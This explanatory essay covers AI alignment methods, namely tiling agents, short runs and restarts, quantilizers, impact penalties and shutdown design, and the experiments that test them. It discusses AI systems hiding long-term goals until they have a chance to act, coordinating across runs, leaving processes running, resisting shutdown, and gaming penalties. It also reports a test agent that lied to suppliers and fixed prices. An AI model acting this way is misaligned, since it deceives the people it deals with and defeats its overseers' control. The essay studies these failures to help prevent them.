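Whoever controls a system's power supply can decide how long it runs, even though an inspector cannot tell from its parameters how far into the future its objective extends. If short runs are enough to keep a system safe, its developers can avoid one of the hardest problems in alignment theory, which is how an AI that keeps building better versions of itself could stay safe indefinitely.

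### Trusting a successor

If an AI replaces itself 10,000 times, and each replacement independently has a 0.01 per cent chance of introducing a catastrophic flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw is about 63 per cent. Testing is too weak to rule this out. For each replacement, the AI would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to be reasonably confident that the chance of a flaw is below 0.01 per cent.

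Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, therefore looked to mathematical proof. If the AI proves each replacement safe from the same axioms, and the axioms are true, the risk does not build up with each replacement. They called such agents "tiling" because each approves a successor with the same goals and a similar way of deciding, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

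The AI has to do this without predicting its successor's actions in detail. Fallenstein and Soares studied this problem in a paper that MIRI announced in *New report* (2015). According to Arbital, an agent in the theory of tiling agents may refer to its successor's actions only in general statements, such as that all of them will be safe.

### The Löbian obstacle

A natural design is an AI that takes an action, including building a successor, only after proving in some mathematical theory $T$ that the action is safe. But this AI cannot approve even an exact copy of itself, a difficulty named after the logician Martin Löb.

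*Working through a small tiling result* gives a simple version in which someone asks a program either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. Its designers want every program in the chain to accept the chocolate, so they call a program good if it accepts chocolate and accepts only good successors.

1. The program accepts a successor only if it can prove in $T$ that the successor is good.
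2. Someone offers it an exact copy of itself. The copy accepts chocolate, so the program only has to prove that the copy will choose good successors.
3. The copy accepts any program that $T$ proves to be good. The original must therefore prove, in $T$, that whatever $T$ proves to be good really is good. Writing $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$", it needs

$$T \vdash \Box\,\mathrm{good}(Y) \rightarrow \mathrm{good}(Y) \quad \text{for every program } Y.$$

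4. Löb's theorem states that if $T$ proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$, then $T$ also proves $P$ itself.
5. Let $Y$ be a program that refuses chocolate. If the original succeeded in step 3, $T$ would prove that $Y$ is good. But $T$ also proves that $Y$ is not good, because $Y$ refuses chocolate. $T$ would then contain a contradiction, and its proofs would be worthless.
6. So if $T$ is consistent, the original cannot complete step 3, and it rejects its own copy.

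Nothing is wrong with the copy, but the original cannot prove that within $T$. It could accept a successor that uses a weaker theory, because a stronger theory can be used to prove a weaker one trustworthy. Each generation would then be able to prove less than the one before, and an AI that started with 100 levels of trust would run out of them after 100 generations.

Yudkowsky did not expect a real AI to work like this. He compared the problem to chess, arguing that someone who cannot say, even in principle, how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power does not understand the game well enough to build Deep Blue. One reader objected that the Chinese economy is also a powerful system that improves itself, and asked why a model based on proofs was any more likely to resemble a future AI. Yudkowsky answered that he would also be interested in a paper on how one economy could build another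 with the same underlying prices, because researchers need some exact model before they can say what it leaves out. Today's language models do not choose their actions by proving theorems, which supports the reader's doubt.

### Partial solutions

The chocolate problem has a partial solution. The original program tries to prove in advance that all of its successors' future proofs are trustworthy, which is more than it can prove. *Working through a small tiling result* changes the definition of "good" so that the program only has to show that a proof will exist whenever a new successor appears. The program can then accept a copy of itself and every successor the old version would have accepted. But it still rejects some harmless programs, such as one that looks for a proof that a proof exists. The post describes the solution as brittle and the idea as at least 13 years old.

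Agents can also avoid the obstacle by reasoning with probabilities, to which Löb's theorem does not apply. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that choose whatever they would have wanted to commit to in advance. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers self-modification over its best alternative.

The assumptions are strong. The agent's reward must depend on what it does, not on how it thinks. Each modification may change only one of the agent's responses and may not set off further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choices as accurately as if it already knew what they were. Demski and his co-authors compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They describe their proofs as sketches and say that such theorems are a long way from giving significant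 practical advice. The theorem applies equally well to an agent with terrible goals.

An unsigned manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to replace this perfect foresight with an average error that shrinks to zero as the agent learns. Even if its proofs are correct, this is weak protection against catastrophe. An agent could make a disastrous change on day 10, day 100, day 1,000 and so on forever, and its average error would still shrink toward zero.

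A commenter on the chocolate problem suggested accepting a small chance of failure in each generation, provided the chances shrink quickly enough. If the first successor has a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong, and each later one has half the chance of the one before, the total risk never exceeds 0.2 per cent. However, each generation has to be twice as reliable as the last, and the estimates need a good justification.

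Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that self-modifying programs should have to supply a proof with every change. This suits properties that programmers can state exactly, such as never writing to files outside one folder, but nobody can yet state "does what people would want" exactly enough to prove it.

An agent's small imperfections matter more the longer it runs. Everitt and colleagues showed that designers do not need to punish self-modification if an agent is perfectly rational and judges the future by its present goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds that this does not hold for imperfect agents, whose performance can deteriorate exponentially in the worst case. Suppose an agent values results 5 per cent less for each step of delay and overlooks any loss that seems smaller than 0.01 units today. It may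 make a modification that will lose it a whole unit in 90 steps, because that loss seems slightly smaller than 0.01 units now. If the agent's run ends after ten steps, the largest loss it can overlook this way is about 0.017 units.

### What a short run avoids

A system that runs for an hour without changing its own program or building a successor never has to decide whether to trust a successor. People decide whether to start the next run, and they use the same program each time. They still have to trust an AI whose actions they cannot predict, but because the program stays the same, they can gather evidence about it. After 3,000 test runs without a failure, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, as long as later runs resemble the tests. Testing the first version of a self-improving AI would provide little evidence about its fiftieth version.

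A fixed program can also protect an AI from its own mistakes. A commenter on the tiling paper imagined an AI that comes to believe it should overwrite all its beliefs with the digits of pi. If it can't do so, nothing happens. But another commenter pointed out that any agent that takes in information is already modifying itself in a sense. So an AI with a fixed program may behave differently in its fiftieth hour than in its first because of what it has read and written since it started. Restarting it removes that material.

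In the comments on *seeking collaborators* (2024), Demski's call for help with tiling research, one researcher suggested that a group aiming only for a pivotal act could keep the learning algorithm fixed and let what it learns become very powerful. Demski replied that nobody knows how to rule out that training has produced an agent inside the system with its own views about self-improvement. He also thinks safety measures should survive self-modification even if nobody plans to allow it, because otherwise designers are fighting their own AI. Keeping runs short gives the AI less time to win that fight, but doesn't remove the underlying conflict.

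### The arithmetic of restarting

Restarting a system does not automatically make it safer. If a system has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in each hour, whatever has happened before, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 hours is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

It makes no difference whether those hours form one continuous run or 1,000 separate ones.

Restarting makes failure less likely if the hazard, meaning the chance of failure in the next hour, grows during a run. Suppose the hazard is 0.001 per cent in the first hour, 0.002 per cent in the second and so on. The chance of at least one failure is about 4.9 per cent in a continuous run of 100 hours but only about 0.1 per cent in 100 one-hour runs. Ten ten-hour runs would reduce the chance to about 0.55 per cent, so a group might get most of the benefit without restarting every hour.

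The hazard could also fall during a run. An agent might be most likely to go wrong at the start, when it could misread its instructions, and become more reliable once it understands the job. Restarting it every hour would then be a serious mistake, because each restart would repeat the riskiest period.

| Hazard | One run of 100 hours | 100 runs of one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1% per hour | 9.5% | 9.5% |
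| Rising, at 0.001% times the hour number | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Falling, from 1% in the first hour to 0.01% in each later hour | 2.0% | 63% |

Even with a constant hazard, restarting can limit the damage by giving a failed system less time to do harm. Suppose a system that fails keeps misbehaving until someone stops it. With a hazard of 0.1 per cent per hour, it would misbehave for an average of about 368 hours during a continuous run of 1,000 hours. Over 1,000 separate one-hour runs, the average total would be one hour. The chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent in both cases.

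A very capable system might well have a rising hazard, because a longer run gives it more time for the deep changes that Benson-Tilsen expects and more chances to examine its values. But even an hour may be a long run for an AI. If it thinks 1,000 times faster than a person, it can do about six weeks of human thinking in that time, so its operators should measure its runs in steps of reasoning as well as in hours. They should also count copies. A thousand copies that work separately for an hour are like 1,000 short runs, but if they exchange messages, they are closer to one long run.

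### Conditions for short runs

These benefits depend on the runs being separate, so the AI must not carry memory from one to the next. If its notes survive the restart, the second run continues from where the first ended, and a rising hazard keeps rising. The AI could leave advice to itself in a code comment or the wording of a report, as well as in a file labelled "memory". Training the next version on records of earlier runs would also carry information over.

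Strict forgetting is hard to combine with a long project. A vaccine project of 1,000 hours cannot start from nothing every hour, so some information has to pass between runs. A table of laboratory measurements is safer to pass on than a page of the AI's own advice, because it has less room for plans or reinterpreted instructions. People can also summarize each run themselves, but they may leave out something the next run needs.

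Clearing memory doesn't stop runs from coordinating either. Demski and his co-authors describe a game in which an agent chooses a red or a green button, forgets its choice and then chooses again, knowing the rules both times. It earns $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing for a mixture. If the agent makes the two choices separately, it may choose red because it expects to choose red the other time, but if it chooses a single policy for both, it picks green twice. Two runs of an AI with the same hidden goal could cooperate in the same way without leaving each other messages.

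The AI must also leave no successors or lasting processes behind. If it starts a week-long training job or a script that checks its email every hour, its work continues after the operators think they have stopped it. The operators must then decide again whether to trust a successor, which is harder because nobody has examined it. They can delete every process on their own computers, but they cannot cancel an order that a factory has already filled or take back what the AI told a contractor by phone.

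Finally, keeping runs short works only if no single run can do irreversible harm. If one run in 1,000 produces a flawed vaccine design, operators who find the flaw can discard the design and start again, losing only an hour's work. But 999 good runs would not make up for one that released a pathogen, and a one-hour limit does not prevent harm that the AI can do in a minute.

### How a pivotal act strains the conditions

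A pivotal act is supposed to change the world permanently, so somebody eventually has to do something irreversible. The safest arrangement would separate the design from the act. The AI could work on a design over hundreds of short runs, with people checking and discarding work after each one, and people would then build the device themselves. Every AI run would be reversible, and people would make the irreversible decision, though that decision would still depend on whether they understood the design.

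This works quite well for vaccines and perhaps for a brain scanner, which people could test before relying on it. It works badly for the plan to melt every GPU, because a small trial could not cover all the places the machines would reach and might warn rival states of an attack.

Acts that need constant enforcement have a different problem, because they take so many runs. Watching for illegal data centres for ten years, for example, would take 87,600 one-hour runs. Even if each run had only a 0.001 per cent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 58 per cent. The AI would also need to remember what it had seen the day before, which would break the rule against carrying memory between runs.

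### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

An AI with almost any long-term goal has reason to behave well while its developers can still retrain it, so a long record of good short runs doesn't by itself show that the AI has good values. The strength of that evidence depends on when an AI that behaved well only to avoid retraining would reveal its actual goal.

Suppose developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that their system has a hidden long-term goal, and they watch it complete 1,000 jobs without misbehaving. If a system with such a goal would misbehave in 1 per cent of jobs, the clean record reduces the probability to about one in 200,000. If it would misbehave only when it had a good chance of success, and none of the jobs offered one, the record leaves the probability at 10 per cent.

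A system can be patient in this sense without memory, because in each run it could check whether this was its opportunity and do honest work if it was not. Restarting removes whatever went wrong during a run, but not a goal that came from training, which is present at the start of every run.

The run that completes a pivotal act may be the best opportunity the AI ever gets, and the one least like its earlier jobs. Short runs make good opportunities harder to find, because the AI would have to achieve something decisive before it was switched off. How much protection this provides depends on what the AI can reach during the run.

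### Loss of competence in long runs

Experiments on whether agents get worse during long runs measure both loss of competence, where an agent still aims at its job but does it badly, and changes in goals, where it works competently toward something else.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, studied competence using tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The tests used tasks of different lengths, timed by how long they take skilled people. Ord found that a constant hazard fitted the agents' results well. If an agent's half-life is $h$, meaning that it succeeds at half of the tasks of that length, its success rate on tasks of length $t$ is

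$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

An agent with a half-life of ten hours would succeed at 25 per cent of 20-hour tasks, and would reach 99 per cent only on tasks shorter than about nine minutes. If the hazard, or chance of failing per unit of time, is also constant during a run, restarting the agent does not make failure less likely. But the data come from comparing short tasks with long ones, so they do not show whether an agent is worse in its tenth hour than in its first. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer than a constant hazard predicts, and Ord suggested that people might be better than agents at correcting their own mistakes.

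Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested agents over long runs in *Vending-Bench*. They gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine, and the model had to order stock, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. A run could exceed 20 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who tried the job once. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with.

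Every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Models forgot orders or wrongly assumed that deliveries had arrived, and then rarely recovered. In one run, Claude decided that its business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The failures had no clear connection with when the model's working memory filled up. They show why restarting can limit damage, since an agent stuck in a false belief may stay stuck until someone clears its memory. These models are now old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

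In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured what share of a model's total error is random, which they called its incoherence, on tasks that included science questions and programming. A model's error is systematic if it gives the same wrong answer every time someone asks a question, and mostly random if its wrong answer changes each time. In all of the tasks and leading models they tested, failures became more incoherent as the models spent longer reasoning and acting. Larger models were more incoherent in some experiments and less in others.

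This suggests that failures in long runs look more like accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, incoherence measures the share of error that is random, so it can rise even as a model improves. If a model's systematic error falls from 10 units to 1 and its random error from 10 to 4, its incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

Short runs also let operators reduce random errors by repeating a task and comparing the answers, an advantage unrelated to hazard. If each of five runs has an independent 10 per cent chance of giving the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, the majority is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. Repetition does not help with systematic errors, which all five runs would share, or with an action that can happen only once.

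### Changes of goal in long runs

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents abandon their goals. They gave each agent a goal in its initial instructions, put it in a simulated stock-trading environment and then exposed it to pressure to pursue a competing objective. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some extent.

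The drift was associated with a growing tendency to copy patterns from earlier in the run. An agent that had spent a long time pursuing one objective tended to keep pursuing it, even when its original instructions called for something else. This resembles a habit more than a considered change of values. Restarting should reduce this kind of risk, which grows during a run, because a new run begins without the pattern.

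*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the stock-trading test with newer models and found that most of them resisted the pressure well. But when the newer models were given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. Among the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. This is direct evidence for the rule against carrying memory between runs. A fresh copy of a reliable model can drift after reading the record of an earlier run that drifted, so a group that restarts its AI every hour but passes on the full record may gain very little.

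None of these experiments shows an agent examining its values and deciding to replace them. An agent can also behave badly without any drift. Andon Labs, the company behind *Vending-Bench*, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had earned an average of about $8,000 in a simulated year on a later version of the test. The model had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund it did not pay, lied to suppliers and agreed on prices with competitors. It was far more competent over a long run than its predecessors. It had not forgotten its goal, and a restart would have given it the same instructions.

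## Stating the task, limiting side effects and checking the plan

Restarting a system does not correct bad instructions. Suppose the operators of a limited AI order it to paint all the cars on Earth pink and do nothing else. The AI could get the first part wrong by painting the cars white and lighting them with pink lamps, because white paint is cheaper. The second part is even harder to get right. It has to rule out painting everything that might be a car, running over people who stand in the way, and leaving behind machines that keep copying themselves after every car is pink. Current agents sometimes do more than they were told to do, even when their orders are much simpler.

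### Telling the AI what to paint

Suppose the operators hold a photograph of a pink car in front of the AI's camera and tell it to make more of these. The AI receives only a grid of coloured points. It might conclude that its goal is to have pink points in the camera's future images, or to get the operators to hold up more photographs, since both goals fit what it has seen.

Feedback from people can also teach an AI the wrong goal. Suppose that, to teach an AI about strawberries, one person puts strawberries and other objects in front of a camera, and a second person presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. The AI could learn the concept "strawberry" or the concept "whatever makes that person press the button", because the two match perfectly during training. An AI that learned the second concept might later study the person and find that a wax strawberry or a threat would also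 get the button pressed.

A chain of causes leads from the strawberry, through the person's eyes and judgment, to the button. One proposed remedy is to require that the AI's goal concern the strawberry itself, and to rule out any goal that depends on the person. To do that, designers would have to find what represents the strawberry in the AI's model of the world, which is an unsolved problem for large neural networks.

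Designers can also make the AI's concepts conservative, meaning fairly simple but including as little as possible beyond the examples. Suppose an AI has learned that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. The simplest rule is "odd numbers", but that also includes 1,000,001. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" includes only nine numbers, and "primes from 3 to 19" only seven. A list of the four examples would be stricter still, but it isn't a simple rule, and the AI could never use it to find a fifth member. An AI that learned a conservative concept of burritos from 20 examples would make a 21st very like them, even if nobody had ever shown it a poisonous burrito as a counterexample.

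A conservative concept of a car would leave out toys, cable cars and photographs. The same principle applies to methods, so an AI that had watched people spray-paint cars in garages would use spray guns, and would turn to nanotechnology only if it had to. But the order was to paint *all* the cars, and an AI with a cautious concept might skip three-wheelers and vintage racing cars and leave the job unfinished. A pivotal act makes this conflict worse. If the act requires brain uploading, for example, the operators have no working device to show the AI, and an AI that keeps close to familiar examples is unlikely to invent one.

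The AI could also ask the user which concept they mean. In a well-known cautionary tale, a system learns to spot camouflaged tanks from photographs, but all the pictures with tanks were taken on sunny days and all the pictures of empty forest on cloudy ones. "Tank", "sunny day" and "bright picture" all fit the data, and "bright picture" is the simplest. A safer system would notice that several fairly simple concepts fit and ask about a case where they differ, such as a tank on a cloudy day. If each answer eliminates half the remaining concepts, ten questions are enough to narrow 1,000 concepts to one. But as Arbital points out, the AI also has to decide which questions are worth the user's time, and ask them without steering the answers.

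The computer scientist Aran Nayebi models alignment as a conversation in which people and AI systems exchange messages until they roughly agree on what they value. He proved that even if everyone is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power, the worst-case number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to the number of separate values. This favours a narrow job such as painting cars over a sovereign's task of serving everything people care about. But he also proved that for systems with limited computing power that learn from samples, the work required can grow exponentially with the number of situations they must tell apart, if the important ones are rare. So no practical set of examples would cover every strange case that a billion cars might present.

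### Limiting effort

Even an AI that knows exactly what a pink car is may try too hard. Like the broomstick, it can never be certain that the job is complete, so it needs a rule for when to stop.

A satisficer told to make 99 per cent of the cars pink may still approve of building a maximiser, which would meet that target and then turn distant planets into tiny pink cars.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer to deal with this problem. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea, which she presented in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a collection of actions weighted by how likely each one is. The weights might reflect how often people would choose each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction $q$. To paint the cars with $q = 0.01$, it could work like this:

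1. Draw 1,000 plans of the sort that human painters might propose.
2. Estimate how many cars each plan would turn pink.
3. Keep the best ten.
4. Choose one of the ten at random.

When $q$ is 1, the system imitates people. As $q$ approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser restricted to plans people might conceivably choose.

The case for safety rests on a short calculation. Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the base distribution and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction $q$, then divides the remaining probabilities by $q$ so that they add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was:

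$$Q(a) \leq \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a)$ be any harm the action would do, measured so that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times what it would be if the AI drew its plan directly from the base distribution. The main attraction of the method is that this bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. Taylor also proved that no other rule gives higher expected utility while satisfying the bound for every possible kind of harm.

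Suppose one plan in a million from the base distribution would cause a catastrophe. With $q = 0.01$, the chance of catastrophe is at most one in 10,000 for each order. That may be acceptable for one order, but over 1,000 separate orders, a system that was always at this limit would have about a 10 per cent chance of causing at least one catastrophe. Quantilization is therefore much better suited to an AI that does one job than to one that people use every day.

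Repetition causes a worse problem when the harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose the AI decides for each car whether to start painting on the left or the right. Another computer records each left as 0 and each right as 1, and after a million cars it runs the record as a program. Each choice is harmless and common, but the sequence could be the code of a dangerous AI. If left and right are equally common and the AI quantilizes each choice separately, it can make either one up to twice as likely. A particular run of $n$ choices can then become up to $2^n$ times as likely, which is about a million times for twenty choices. The AI could avoid this by quantilizing the whole sequence once, but this would improve its score much less because it would make only one selection instead of many.

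MIRI suggests that a quantilizer, unlike a satisficer, might not delegate the job to a maximiser, because people asked to paint cars would rarely do that. But this depends on whose plans make up the base distribution. If they came from software engineers, "train an AI agent to do it" might be one of the most common, and perhaps one of the highest-scoring.

The bound is also of little use unless the base distribution is safe. For example, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) considers quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, in which every option is equally likely whether or not a person would ever choose it. There is no reason to think that a random option is safe, so a guarantee of being at most 100 times worse gives little assurance.

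Chatbot developers already use a looser version of the idea. When they train a model on people's ratings, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. This penalty is usually based on the average of the logarithm of $Q(a)/\gamma(a)$, which can stay small even when a rare disaster becomes much more likely. A model that raised the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in 100, and otherwise behaved as before, would score only about 0.08 on this measure. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ scores about 4.6, yet it could raise the same chance to at most one in 10,000.

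### A base distribution without pivotal plans

A bound that limits catastrophic plans also limits brilliant ones to the same degree. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* illustrates this with a hypothetical quantilizer built from a language model. The operators ask the model to write a good and extremely capable person's description of how they would do the job. A single sample is roughly what such a person would propose, so it is very unlikely to be a plan for taking over the world and equally unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry.

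Drawing many samples and keeping the best makes the plans more powerful and less typical. The model might write as a biologist having the best idea of their life, as one whose very useful invention has the side effect of making engineered pandemics easier, or even as a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist.

Suppose capable people would produce a workable design for a brain-uploading device once in a trillion attempts. With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer would produce one at most once in ten billion attempts. To make success likely, $q$ would have to be around one in a trillion. The AI would then need about a trillion samples, and the bound on the probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe would exceed 100 per cent, so it would no longer limit the risk.

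A reader of the post replied that quantilizers were meant only to be safer than systems that do not start from human behaviour, not to improve on models that imitate people. That is a fair defence, but it means that quantilizers suit jobs people could nearly do themselves, such as organising a very large painting campaign. If Yudkowsky is right that a pivotal act needs ideas people could not work out, the plan will be missing from any base distribution that people have good reason to trust. Quantilizers look more useful if people lack time or workers rather than ideas.

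### What the tests of quantilizers found

People's behaviour can be safe on average and still be a poor guide to what the best-scoring part of it will do. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows when this matters. He splits the true value of an action into the score the designers wrote down, $U$, and a hidden part, $I$, that they left out. He assumes that human demonstrations are adequate, in the sense that their average hidden part is no worse than $-k$. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least

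$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[U] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

With a written score of 50, a $k$ of 2 and a $q$ of 0.1, the true value is at least 30.

This guarantee disappears if the hidden part can also be very good. Suppose half of all painters work slowly and air the garage, which does a lot of unrecorded good, while the other half work fast and fill the neighbourhood with fumes, which does as much unrecorded harm. Averaged over all painters, the good and harm cancel out. But the fast painters paint more cars, so they make up the entire top 1 per cent, and the quantilizer selects the hidden harm without the good that offset it. Carey proves that when the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

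He then tried the method in three computer games, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations for each. In every game the agent received a faulty score, and he compared quantilizers with an agent that maximised the score and one that imitated people.

| Game | Score given to the agent | What the maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing | Somewhat worse |
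| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | How far forward it leans | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at $q = 0.01$, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the maximiser on true performance in all three games. According to the paper's abstract, they outperformed the baselines, but they clearly beat imitation only in Hopper. They did slightly worse than imitation in Pinball, the only game where the theory offered any guarantee. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks that only approximated the ideal rule, which may explain part of the gap. The results support quantilizing over maximising a bad score, but they give much less reason to think it improves on imitating people.

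### Limiting side effects

An AI that pursues the right goal with modest effort can still do harm that nobody thought to forbid, for example by choosing a cheap paint that is poisonous. Designers could try to list every such harm, or they could tell the AI to avoid all large effects, hoping that "large" is easier to define than "bad".

Yudkowsky's case for cautious genies, in his debate with Christiano on Arbital, relied on this hope, but he expected a naive version to end with the entire universe rearranged to minimise "impact". Christiano thought a rule against harm was unlikely to work unless it involved predicting what the user would call harmful.

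Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed, is an attempt at such a rule. It never mentions human values. The designers give the AI its real task and also a set of auxiliary goals, which they can generate at random. The AI does not pursue the auxiliary goals, but it keeps track of how well it could achieve each one if it tried. Before acting, it compares what it could achieve after the action with what it could achieve after doing nothing for a moment. Writing $Q_i(s,a)$ for its ability to achieve auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, its reward becomes

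$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\bigr|.$$

The designers choose $\lambda$, which sets how heavily changes count.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, the AI could currently score 10 on each, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Painting one car earns 1 point and uses up some solvent, which lowers one of the three scores to 9. The average change is a third of a point, so the total after the penalty is about 0.83. Seizing a paint factory earns 5 points, but it raises two of the scores to 40 and 30, because a factory is useful for many things. The average change is then 16.7 and the total is about −3.3, so the AI paints the car. Because the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, it discourages the AI from both acquiring power and breaking things.

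Turner and colleagues first tested this in small grid worlds. Agents went around a crate when pushing it would have jammed it permanently in a corner, and they left their off-switch alone. Later tests used much larger environments derived from the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. With just one randomly generated auxiliary goal, the agents finished their task with modest overhead and avoided many side effects. This is encouraging, since random goals contain no information about what people want. But the agents were far too weak to look for loopholes in the penalty.

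The effect of a penalty on side effects depends on what the AI compares the world with. If it compares the world with how it was at the start, every natural change adds to the penalty. Cars rust and trees grow, so the best way to keep the penalty low is to freeze everything within reach. If it compares the world with how things would have gone without it, it no longer has a reason to freeze everything, but it does have a reason to cancel out its own effects. Suppose the AI paints cars pink, which makes them easier for drivers to see and saves 1,000 lives a year. Those survivors are a large effect, so the AI could lower its penalty by causing 1,000 deaths.

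Attainable utility preservation mostly avoids both failures because it compares each action with doing nothing from the present moment. Once the cars are pink, the survivors are part of the present, and the AI gains nothing by cancelling them out. But the penalty has to count each effect when the AI sets it in motion. After a self-copying paint machine has escaped, doing nothing leaves it loose, so the AI incurs no further penalty while it spreads. The penalty also measures only the AI's own abilities, so the AI could build a helper that transforms the world but leaves the AI no more and no less able to achieve its auxiliary goals.

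An AI can also try too hard to have a low impact. If it searches for the smallest possible penalty, it may find a way to keep the measured impact small while the real impact is large. If a cruder measure depends on whether people notice a change, the AI might tamper with their memories. Designers would therefore have to limit how hard the AI works to reduce the penalty, as well as how hard it works on the painting.

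### Low impact and a world-changing job

A pivotal act is supposed to change the world more than almost anything else, and even painting every car on Earth would be a huge change. A heavy penalty on changing the world would stop the AI from doing the job at all, while a light one might allow the side effects it was meant to prevent.

Penalizing impact gives the weakest protection against side effects on the jobs that require the most impact. Suppose the finished job is worth 100 points to the AI and necessarily causes 1,000 units of impact. The AI will do the job only if the penalty is less than 0.1 points per unit. It will then accept an unnecessary side effect of one unit whenever that improves the job by 0.1 per cent. For a job that causes only ten units of impact, the designers could set the penalty at almost 10 points per unit, so the same side effect would carry a penalty about a hundred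 times as large.

The operators could exempt the change they asked for, but they would have to decide where it ends. If the AI melts every GPU and a hospital scanner stops working, they would need to have decided whether that failure is part of the task or a side effect. They would have to answer thousands of such questions in advance, which is much of the work that a general measure of impact was supposed to save.

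Asking the AI only for a design might help, because printing a blueprint changes very little and people then cause the large change themselves. But if the measure of side effects counts the blueprint's later consequences, it penalizes the AI for the whole pivotal act again. If it ignores them, a blueprint with a hidden flaw gets the same penalty as a good one, and only the people who read it can tell the difference.

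### Plans that people can stop

Suppose the AI has painted half the cars when doctors discover that the paint causes cancer. Switching off the AI does not help if thousands of robots carry on spraying. A plan is abortable if the operators can quickly turn it into a low-impact plan at any moment. Everything the AI has set in motion has to stop too, including any machines that copy themselves.

The order of the steps greatly affects how much damage remains if the operators stop a plan partway. If an AI strips the old paint from a billion cars before repainting any of them, stopping it could leave a billion cars rusting. If 10,000 workshops each finish one car before starting the next, stopping leaves 10,000 unfinished cars. A plan to destroy chips is harder to make abortable, because the operators can stop the destruction but cannot undo it.

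The AI must also let people stop it. An AI that cares about painting cars has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, since it can't paint cars afterwards. If its designers try to fix this by making shutdown as rewarding as painting, a slight error gives the AI a reason to cause shutdown if the reward is too high, or to prevent it if the reward is too low.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an AI that has no preference about how long it runs. Suppose the operators may switch it off at noon or at six. It prefers painting 100 cars to 80 if it will stop at noon, and 300 to 200 if it will stop at six. But it has no preference between painting 100 cars by noon and 300 by six, so it has no reason to spend effort on running until six.

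Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent. A small bonus, such as one extra car, would make an indifferent agent prefer whichever option included it, but an agent that lacks a preference would still lack one. Thornley and colleagues tried to train agents to lack preferences between run lengths by reducing the reward for a run length the more often the agent had recently chosen it. An agent trained this way does best by varying its run length at random and working well at whatever length it gets. Agents learned to do both in small grid worlds, but those worlds offered only a few run lengths and a few coins to collect, so the results do not settle whether the lack of preference would last in more varied situations. An agent with no preference about shutdown also has no reason of its own to repair a broken off-switch.

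Nayebi deals with the off-switch directly. He gives the agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority:

1. Propose each action and wait for a person to approve it.
2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects, compared with doing nothing.
5. Do the task.

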